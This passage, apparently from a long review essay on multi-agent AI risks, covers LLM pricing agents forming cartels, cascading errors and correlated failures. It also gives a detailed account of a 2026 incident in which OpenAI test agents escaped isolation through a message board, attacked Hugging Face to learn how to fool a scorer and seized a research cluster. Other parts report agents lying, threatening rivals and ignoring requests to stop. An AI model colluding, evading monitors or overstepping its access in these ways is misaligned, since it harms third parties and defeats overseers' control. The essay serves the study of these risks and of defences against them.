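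The wording of instructions mattered in auctions too. Two GPT-4 bidders repeatedly competed for an item that was worth the same to both. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions emphasised that low bids save money, but only 0.6% when they emphasised that high bids win more often.

None of these agents could talk to each other. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a simulated market with an optional chat channel, where models from every major developer formed cartels without being told to. One seller suggested that everyone ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut. The prompt had described the agent's role as purely execution, which may have discouraged it from considering whether price-fixing was legal. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the AI testing company Andon Labs, in which language models colluded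 through the means of communication available to them.

Companies are starting to use such models to set real prices. Fish and colleagues mention several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, that have adopted generative AI pricing tools. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from Anthropic for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude. Firms that adopted AI pricing of any kind have increased their markups faster than others, according to a 2026 study that Fish and colleagues cite. Collusion could be one cause, but software that is better at guessing what each customer will pay could also raise markups.

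### When the sellers are different

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Its model predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other, because the impatient seller has more to gain by undercutting.

Suppose one of the headphone shops has a *d* of 0.9 and the other 0.4. The second shop's *d* is below the required one half, so it won't hold the price if they split the profit equally. A shop that gets a share *s* of the joint profit will hold the price if *s*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *s* must be at least 1 − *d*. The impatient shop therefore needs 60% of the profit and the patient one only 10%. They could still collude if they split the profit 60–40 in the impatient shop's favor, but two programs that can only observe each other's prices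 might never find that split.

The experiments are less reassuring. Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent the first version of the instructions and its competitor the second, and both still charged more than the competitive price. They also told some agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, but the average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future may have made the agents think about it more, and these agents' plans were more likely to discuss price wars. The instruction was also rather weak, because a seller with a *d* of 0.95 prefers earlier profit too and is easily patient enough to collude.

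### Fines, bans and the law

The January 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested two remedies in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products, and they could collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one product and mostly leaving the other to its rival. A language model controlled each firm: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs of firms used the same model and three used different models, and both kinds of pair colluded about as much.

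Each set of rules had 90 runs. Monitoring with penalties nearly eliminated severe collusion, but a written ban in the prompt only reduced it from 50% of runs to 44.4%. GPT-5 Mini's average score on a collusion scale from 0 to 4 rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the written ban.

The penalty system included warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and temporary exclusion from the market. In theory, penalties deter a purely selfish firm if the penalty times the chance of getting caught is at least the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $400. But knowing the rules wasn't enough to make the agents comply. The system issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

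The results may also overstate the benefit to customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion by a firm's dominance of one product and its specialisation in it, which were also two of the monitor's four warning signs. The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to stay below the thresholds and still keep prices high. The firms' total profit was about 16% lower with penalties than without rules, but some of that drop may have come from fines instead of lower prices.

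Hammond and colleagues found only a few other proposals for preventing collusion between AI systems, nearly all for narrow economic settings. Examples include making sellers choose from more widely spaced prices and changing how an online marketplace chooses which seller's offer to feature most prominently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite work by Idowu and others on adapting remedies for human cartels, such as leniency for members who report the others. It can be hard to establish which agent was responsible, though, and an agent's identity is easy to change.

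A more basic legal difficulty is that antitrust policy usually targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues explain. Two merchants who separately hand their pricing to a language model haven't made one, even if their customers end up paying too much. The merchants may be acting in good faith and not suspect a problem. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered that it wouldn't.

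Recent legal action in the United States has mostly concerned competitors that share software. A California law in force since January 2026 bars firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. RealPage's software recommended rents to competing landlords, and a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 would restrict the company's use of their private data. Neither measure clearly covers two shops whose separate agents learn only from public prices. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* argues that language models create a risk of coordination even without shared data infrastructure.

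A ban on telling agents to collude would not cover the agents in these experiments, which had no such instructions. Regulators could also investigate any market with high prices, but high prices can have innocent causes, and collusion is hard to detect from market outcomes alone. A position paper cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* calls for certifying AI reasoning agents before they may make market decisions. Regulators could base certification on simulated markets like those of Fish and colleagues, but a merchant could change the price after the agent passed by rewording one sentence of its instructions.

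## Large groups of agents: spreading errors, unstable dynamics and collective action

Collusion can start with two sellers, but other dangers grow with the size of the group. The 2020 agenda barely discusses them. Dafoe and colleagues remark that, from the planner perspective, a very large population starts to resemble a problem in statistical physics, but they don't give the idea its own section.

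In a large group of AI agents, individual differences may not average out, because agents react to one another and many run on the same model. The differences between molecules in a gas do average out, which is why a physicist can predict its pressure without following any single molecule. Four of the seven risk factors in the 2025 report concern what can happen when differences between agents do not average out: network effects, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency and multi-agent security.

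### How errors travel

Hammond and colleagues point out that a network of connected nodes, such as people or programs, can do harm even when every node works as intended. They expect AI to make networks larger, faster and more densely connected, because software is easy to copy, acts quickly and can interact with many kinds of partner.

Case Study 7 in their report measures how much factual information is lost when a model repeatedly rewrites a news article. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, for example for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions and GPT-4 marked its answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

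Accuracy fell from 96% to 58.5% over eight rewrites. If every rewrite loses the same fraction of what is left, each loses about 6% (96% × 0.94⁸ ≈ 58.5%). At that rate, one rewrite would leave 90% of the answers correct, a drop a reader might not notice. Ten would leave 52%, and twenty would leave 28%.

So the shape of the network affects how much of the original article survives, even when the amount of rewriting is the same. If ten websites each rewrite the original, all ten versions keep about 90%. If each website rewrites the previous one's version, the tenth keeps only 52%.

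The constant rate is an assumption, and the loss might slow once the most fragile details are gone. A lower score also doesn't show that an article has become false, because the score doesn't separate missing facts from wrong ones. A funny version for teenagers may just leave out a date. A better model than GPT-3.5 may lose less. But even at a loss of 1% per rewrite, the score would fall to 60% after about 47 rewrites, so longer chains could cancel out the benefit of better models.

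Instructions can decay in the same way. If one agent delegates a job to a second, which delegates part of it to a third, the third may end up working towards something nobody asked for.

In a discussion, a fact known to one agent may never reach the others. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that showed the other option was right were known only to individual agents. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, while groups built on the other models were right 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

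Another Anthropic experiment tested the opposite weakness, trusting peers too readily. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Making agents more sceptical in general wouldn't solve both problems, because they would catch more lies but might also dismiss the one peer that knows something important.

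### Many agents, one model

Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so large numbers of agents may depend on the same few models. Hammond and colleagues warn that these agents could share weaknesses and fail together.

Suppose 1,000 assistants each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten assistants will make it each day, and almost never more than 25. If all 1,000 respond identically to the same events, none will make the mistake on 99 days out of 100, and all of them will make it on the other day. The average is ten a day in both cases, but an office that can correct ten mistakes a day can cope only with the first.

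Correlation also undermines safety checks. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three. Three copies of one model with the same blind spots could let through the full 10%.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that this similarity is strong. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When a group had to create "something impressive", more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

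The consequences were worse when agents shared a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. Asking more often makes sense for one agent if the others don't do it, but all of them did, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

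Anthropic expects less similarity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. Hammond and colleagues propose remedies including using a greater variety of models, introducing updates gradually and watching for correlated behaviour. Variety may help less than it appears to, because developers train different models on much of the same data.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, extends the argument to misbehaviour. Anderson argues that a model could behave well in most situations and badly in a particular one, and that every copy in that situation might then go wrong together. This differs from the dangerous AI people often imagine, which pursues one hidden goal everywhere. A monitor built on the same model might go wrong too, so Anderson recommends monitors from a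 different family of models.

### Feedback loops and the flash crash

Most of the game theory in the earlier sections concerns equilibria. But agents that keep adapting to one another may never reach one, or may do a lot of damage before they do.

In a *feedback loop*, a system's output becomes part of its input. Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 1%, and trading programs respond to any fall by selling enough shares to cause a further fall *k* times as large. If *k* is less than 1, the total fall is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) per cent, which is 2% when *k* is 0.5, 5% when it is 0.8, and 10% when it is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and the price keeps falling until something else stops it.

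The standard example of a fast loop is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before, partly because of high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell far faster than people can. According to Hammond and colleagues, more recent studies have concluded that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market but did not cause it.

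In the formula, the programs raised *k* but did not supply the first 1%. A regulator who looked only for a faulty program might not find one, because each program could be doing what its owner wanted. Regulators can instead interrupt the loop, as they did in 2010 by briefly halting trading. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar pauses for AI agents in critical areas, along with limits on how many agents interact and charges like those for driving in a congested city. Even a tiny charge per request would have discouraged Anthropic's agents from making 2.4 million requests.

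Feedback can also produce cycles. Q-learning, the method used in the early pricing experiments, reliably finds the best strategy for a single agent under modest conditions, but several learners can keep adjusting to one another's strategies without settling. Hammond and colleagues also cite work showing that automated bidders may never settle on honest bids, even in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

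In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences at the start lead to completely different results later, which makes long-range prediction impossible. In theoretical models of learning agents, chaos can become the norm as the number of agents grows. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

However, language-model agents do get into feedback loops. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They retaliated by shutting down their rivals' work and locking them out, which gave the rivals more reason to retaliate.

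Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. But the stronger models often locked the others out before making peace, which makes the result less encouraging than it seems. A later apology would be much less useful in a system where actions are hard to undo.

Researchers know less about large populations outside the laboratory. *Interaction-emergent risks in closed multi-agent systems* (Myers, 2026) draws on 35 papers about Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. Myers argues that the 2025 report names destabilising dynamics but leaves out patterns that appear on the forum and are made worse by models' tendency to agree with each other. However, bot farms have contaminated the data, so it can be hard to know whose behaviour a pattern reflects.

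### Can a group have a goal of its own?

The actions of many agents can cause a bank run or flood a queue without the group having a goal of its own. *Emergent agency* is a stronger idea because it ascribes abilities or goals to the group itself.

Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group only when this helps to predict its behaviour. For example, saying that a termite colony is building a mound helps to predict much of what the colony will do next, whereas saying that one termite intends to build a mound is not very useful. In their hypothetical AI example, moderation programs on a social network each only filter content or try to keep users engaged, but together they gradually shift the users' political views.

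A group can do more work than one member without having any new ability. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, coordinating through a shared forum. The agents built on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (pieces of text). Agents that searched separately found 21 while processing 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the projects that the separate agents had not searched. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found flaws at similar rates per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group mainly looked in different places.

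There is better evidence that good behaviour in individuals doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group. Anderson cites work by Shen and others in which organisations of AI agents often acted less ethically than the same model did alone. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that a group of agents can fail to accept correction from people even when each agent in it does.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues had no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents and called the prospect "somewhat speculative". In July 2026, OpenAI had an incident that is much harder to dismiss.

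### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

Some of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that the specified weakness is no use in 30–40% of the tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

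Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

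The early explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) on 22 July, was that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in how OpenAI scored it. The agents had already worked out the secret codes, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer.

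An AI model classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' records. It classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and finding solutions or records as the main motive for around 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes looking for solutions online as a primary driver, so the two accounts differ in emphasis.

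The scorer the agents were guarding against did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the codes they had. In effect, an error had spread through the network with its details intact. The agents had little chance to correct it, because each one's run ended when it submitted an answer, and it never received its score.

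The group worked somewhat like an organisation. One agent with a large remaining budget sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own run, so that the others could learn from the results. But coordination was patchy. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

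Many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Others withdrew, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none actually did.

The attackers ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face needed an emergency response, but according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, its systems and customers suffered no major damage. Agents in a separate test then used keys that the first group had left behind to gain control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The takeover set off an alarm on 19 July, eleven days after the message board appeared. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned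 reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI set the scope of the independent inquiry and could remove confidential details. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and these agents often made mistakes. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received free use of its models but no payment. Despite these limits, their account of the main events is close to OpenAI's.

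### Which of the report's categories fit

The incident is easiest to classify as collusion, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI, their developer, wanted them to work separately. The match is not exact, since Hammond and colleagues had in mind agents that should compete. There was also some miscoordination, as agents with a shared aim got in one another's way.

The risk factors are less help in choosing a category, because all seven apply:

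| Risk factor | What happened |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents could not see how OpenAI scored the test and guessed wrongly |
| Network effects | Discoveries, and the false belief about the scorer, spread through the board |
| Selection pressures | Earlier training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating |
| Destabilising dynamics | After one agent's discovery, the share of active agents in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% |
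| Commitment and trust | Agents pressed others to keep promises to take risks, and some later signed messages to prove who they were |
| Emergent agency | The group achieved things that one agent probably could not have |
| Multi-agent security | Agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate pooled what they knew to get past its defences |

A list that fits so completely can help investigators check that they have missed nothing, but it doesn't show which factor mattered most or what OpenAI should fix first. The multi-agent security category also covers deliberate attacks on or through networks of agents. In one such attack, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used a group of Claude agents for espionage.

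Emergent agency is the most interesting entry. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments required one agent to end its run while others watched, which a lone agent cannot do. But the investigators say they can't tell how much collaboration helped the agents overall and how much it distracted them.

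It is less clear whether the group had its own goal. All the agents wanted to get past the same scorer, so they could work together without any new goal. Self-sacrifice is better evidence that the group itself was trying to beat the scorer. Several agents tried to send information to others after their own runs ended, which an agent that cares only about passing its own task has no reason to do. This evidence is weaker for agents that thought they had already spoiled their own chances, since they had little left to lose.

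OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents work together and share tasks. If so, the group's behaviour is a collection of individual habits applied in the wrong setting. This doesn't rule out emergent agency, because a termite mound also comes from individual habits, but it suggests that developers could change the group's behaviour by changing how they train its members.

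Anderson's more worrying prediction is that such groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Agents with ambitious goals need help more often, so they have more reason to recruit others, and the groups that survive attempts to remove them will be the most persistent. Anderson acknowledges that the evidence from July is mixed. The agents looked for help because their tasks were impossible, and the group kept to the unambitious aim of passing a test.

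The message board's history doesn't clearly support the argument about survival either. On 6 July, OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier board while repairing a service that the agents had overloaded. A new one appeared two days later, but the agent that started the main board did not know that others had already set up another one that day. Similar agents with similar problems seem to have had the same idea more than once, as when 18 of 30 agents chose the same name.

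That may be harder to deal with than a persistent group, because breaking up one group would do little if new agents from the same model could form another within hours. The problem also doesn't seem limited to one company. Anderson reports that during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories.

### Would testing the agents together have caught it?

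Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They recommended testing groups of agents for dangerous abilities, such as colluding and bypassing safeguards.

Developers had done little of this by the time of the incident. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent test in the documents that companies publish with new models: some basic ones for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Li and colleagues explain that tests of single agents cannot predict risks that arise from interaction. Nobody outside OpenAI told these agents to attack Hugging Face, but Li and colleagues also found that safety tests focus more on outside pressure, such as an attacker's instructions, than on an agent's own tendencies.

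A test with a small group of agents could easily have missed the beginning of the incident, because rare behaviour may appear only when many agents are running. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A test with 100 agents would have a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run with 30,000 would have a 95% chance.

But testers could set up a board themselves in a secure environment, give some agents impossible tasks, and have other agents invite them to join something forbidden. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, over 90% joined quickly. If agents in general were nearly that willing, a test with ten of them would probably have shown it. The share for agents in general may be lower, since most of the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat.

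Testers would also need to copy the conditions of the real run. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Even if the rate fell from one agent in 100 to one in 10,000, about three agents in a group of 30,000 would still try, and one may be enough if it can tell the others how.

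Testing agents together would therefore probably have revealed their willingness to follow one another, though perhaps not how they escaped. OpenAI also had simpler ways to catch the incident. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled the overloaded service in July did not understand what this meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI had systems that monitor agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

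OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this training will need care, because an agent that has learned to ignore its peers may ignore the only one that has noticed a mistake. A shared forum allowed the July attack to spread, but Anthropic also proposes one as a possible fix for flooded queues.

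## Why the emphasis moved from capabilities to risks

Researchers in Cooperative AI began to write more about dangers well before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack can't explain the change. In their February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues wrote that most of the risks it covered had not yet emerged.

The 2025 report also deliberately "almost entirely neglect[s]" the possible benefits of advanced multi-agent systems. According to the report, these include help for people who want to cooperate, greater robustness, and more evenly shared gains from AI. Its lack of success stories therefore doesn't show that there were none.

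There are at least five possible explanations for the change of emphasis, and each leads one to expect different things in the record:

| Possible explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Language models supplied much of the understanding and communication that the 2020 agenda had asked for, which left mainly the dangers | The change follows the arrival of capable language models, and funders lose interest in abilities that those models already have |
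| Researchers realised that cooperative abilities are also useful for doing harm | Warnings or incidents come before the change, and funders become choosier about which abilities they support |
| The intended readers changed from machine-learning researchers to safety institutes and governments | Officials take part early, and later work includes tests and rules that they could use |
| Research on cooperative capabilities stalled | Projects and competitions dry up, or researchers write that their methods failed |
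| Nothing much changed, and the two documents simply had different purposes | Some researchers were already studying risks by 2020, and others still worked on capabilities after 2025 |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The dates, the people involved and the projects that received money help to tell them apart.

### From a government taskforce to a published report

The 2025 report began in 2023. Researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation organised it after preliminary discussions with members of the British government's AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. That year, the foundation and Apart Research, an AI safety group, held a Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon, where participants produced some of the report's case studies.

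On 9 December 2023, nearly three years after the 2020 agenda, Hammond presented an outline at a workshop just before that year's NeurIPS conference. Hammond joked that the organisers had asked for solutions this time, but that the talk was still "a big list of risks".

The outline already had both questions that the published report uses to sort failures, and all three kinds of failure. Its eight risk factors were close to the final seven plus problems with training data. The published report has no separate entry for training data, though its entry on selection pressures covers bad habits that agents learn from human examples. Most of the change in emphasis had therefore happened within three years of the agenda, and the authors spent the next 14 months filling in the details.

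Hammond argued in the talk that advanced multi-agent systems were coming soon, including in high-stakes situations, and that their risks would differ in kind from those of a single system. Hammond also argued that too few people were working on those risks, although there were plenty of ways to make progress. This argument doesn't depend on how much progress researchers had made over the previous three years on the four capabilities from 2020.

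### Older work on risks

Some researchers wrote about multi-agent risks before the 2020 agenda came out. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Mogul on failures that emerge only when systems interact, though it wasn't about advanced AI.

Hammond and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by David Manheim as the one most similar to theirs. Manheim explains multi-agent failures through *over-optimisation*, in which a system performs well by its designers' measure but stops doing what they intended when conditions change or the measure turns out to be slightly wrong. Suppose a company rewards its sales agent for the number of deals it closes. This works while the customers are people, who accept a reasonable price. If the customers' own agents learn to hold out for discounts, the sales agent can keep its score high by giving away the company's profit. Hammond and colleagues find this approach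 helpful for some of their risk factors but don't think it captures all of them.

In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote about catastrophic risks from delegating decisions to AI systems, and about the responsibilities of the people who delegate. That year, Jesse Clifton also published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving AI powerful enough to transform society. According to Hammond and colleagues, Clifton prioritized describing promising research over explaining the risks themselves. His agenda therefore had much the same format as the one by Dafoe and colleagues, even though conflict was central to it.

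The field was already concerned with risks in 2020. Its best-known document that year was mainly about capabilities, but other people were writing about the dangers.

Clifton's career suggests that these two lines of work then merged. In early 2022, Clifton and Sammy Martin gave a seminar on "differential progress", an idea much like differential development, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's series. The programme listed Clifton under both the foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Clifton later helped organise and edit the 2025 report and contributed to its sections on information asymmetries, selection pressures and commitment. Clifton also worked on its conflict section with two people who co-wrote the 2020 agenda. Manheim, Critch and Krueger aren't among the report's authors, so their work seems to have reached it mainly through their publications.

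### Did language models leave only the dangers?

The dates fit this explanation quite well. Work on the report began in 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. Hammond and colleagues also write that advanced AI can send and process so much information that the most important research on miscoordination will concern cases where agents can't use that ability, for example because messages take too long or the information is private. Researchers in the field seem to expect other people to solve the ordinary communication problems.

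The Cooperative AI Foundation's rules for grants have a similar effect. The foundation explains in *Research Grants 2025* that it tries not to fund work that would probably happen soon without its support, such as research with commercial value. Companies already have reason to sell agents that communicate well. The foundation is also much less likely to fund research on agents that all share a goal because, it says, the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives.

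This explanation has more trouble with the contents of the 2025 report. If language models had supplied two of the four capabilities, one would expect the remaining worries to be about commitments and institutions. Yet four of the seven risk factors had no section in the 2020 agenda at all. Nor had the old problems gone away, since fluent agents still failed at simple shared tasks in later experiments. And when the foundation set its priorities for 2025, it put understanding and evaluating "cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities" first. (A *propensity* is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do.)

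Language models probably mattered instead because companies could sell them as agents. If a program trained to play Hanabi misunderstands its partner, the pair loses a card game, but an agent with access to someone's email and bank account can do real damage. Hammond's talk began with the claim that such systems were coming soon, which would have been much harder to defend in 2020. On this view, the prospect of deployment changed researchers' priorities, whether or not the agents had become good at cooperating.

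### Abilities that can be used for harm

Dafoe and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that whatever makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since made the point in several ways. In its strategy for 2024, it said that it wanted to "control" cooperation between AI systems rather than "encourage" it, because such cooperation is sometimes undesirable. Its guidance for grant applicants describes many capabilities as dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. The foundation is particularly likely to fund definitions and measurements that can tell the two apart.

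These statements help explain why collusion became one of the three main failures, but they don't explain the timing well, because the worry was there from the start. Something else must have made it more prominent by 2023.

Clear cases of harm came later. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, the simulation of competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to that training and to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI likewise suspects that training agents to work together contributed to the July 2026 incident.

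In both cases, training meant to make agents better at dealing with others made them behave worse, which supports the 2020 warning. However, both cases came too late to influence a list of risks that Hammond presented in December 2023.

The foundation has mostly tried to measure capabilities rather than withdraw from research on them. One might also have expected it to withdraw if fear of misuse had been the main cause of the change in emphasis. Its choice fits the argument in *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner* that other people will develop these abilities anyway.

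### Writing for officials

The most direct evidence is for a change of audience. In 2020 no government had an AI safety institute to write for. By the time of Hammond's talk, the UK was setting one up, and Hammond said the group was about to propose multi-agent safety tests to it. The authors presented early versions of the report to several organisations that train or house AI safety researchers, including MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI.

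The published report also has a section on governance, some of which would be of little use to someone training agents to play games. It discusses, for example, who should pay when several agents cause a loss together. The law often makes people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, and there are few court decisions on what the developer or user of an AI agent ought to expect from it. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent together wreck a company's accounts in a way nobody foresaw, possibly nobody is liable. Even if the people behind both agents are responsible, a court still has to divide the blame. Hammond and colleagues think the existing rule of joint and several liability could help with that, since it lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of those responsible.

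Contacts with officials continued after 2023. According to Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, the foundation took part in the 2024 consultation on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act and argued for including multi-agent risks. In February 2026, it held a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo that followed, which the foundation announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, recommends five kinds of action:

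- Identify agents through standard IDs and registries of models.
- Evaluate how they behave when they interact with other systems.
- Monitor them continuously, with automatic ways to contain a problem.
- Report incidents before they spread.
- Use liability, insurance and the rules for public purchasing to reward responsible behaviour.

The Cooperative AI Foundation then planned a seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, on how to put these ideas into practice. The speakers include Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee writing technical standards for AI.

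Machine-learning researchers are still part of the audience. The 2025 report contains many research proposals, and the foundation ran contests at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024. It is also unclear whether talking to officials led the foundation to concentrate on risks, or whether it sought them out because it was already worried. In its 2024 strategy, the foundation complained that universities, AI companies and governments all paid too little attention to Cooperative AI, so it was plainly looking for new readers as well as responding to them. Either way, someone who wants a safety institute to test for a problem has to describe it first, and a list of failures is a more natural way to do that than a list of desirable skills.

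### Where the foundation's money went

Grants are a better guide than documents to what researchers were doing. By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had published details of 12 grants dating back to 2021, worth roughly $3 million. Nearly all funded work on building, understanding or measuring cooperation. For example, one supported research on how agents can signal their intentions, and another on how norms emerge among self-interested agents.

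Risks were a concern from the beginning, though. One of the earliest grants, of $500,000, helped Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab was meant to develop theory that would make machines better at cooperating, and to understand how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure".

Six of the 12 grants went to projects led by people who later co-wrote the 2025 report: Conitzer, Foerster, Schroeder de Witt, Khan, Barfuss, Parkes and Wellman. Foerster and Schroeder de Witt shared a grant for research on agents that learn alongside one another. Foerster later led the report's section on miscoordination, and Schroeder de Witt led the one on security. Many of the same people worked on both capabilities and risks, rather than one group replacing the other.

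In July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation described five newer grants:

| Project | First year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Helping agents adapt quickly to new teams | 2024 | $150,974 |
| Helping people negotiate in humanitarian crises | 2024 | $213,707 |
| How models acquire goals such as spite | 2025 | £74,344 |
| Measuring how well AI systems can coerce others | 2025 | 639,830 Swedish kronor |
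| Risks to international security when AI agents interact | 2025 | 373,000 Swedish kronor |

The two projects that began in 2024 build useful abilities, while the three from 2025 concern dangers. The first two received about $365,000 and the other three roughly $200,000. The foundation may be starting to change what it funds, but five grants are too few to be sure, and it had made four more in 2025 that it had not yet described. The distinction between abilities and dangers is also rather arbitrary. The coercion project will measure abilities that make commitments more credible, so the 2020 agenda could easily have included it.

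### Did research on capabilities stall?

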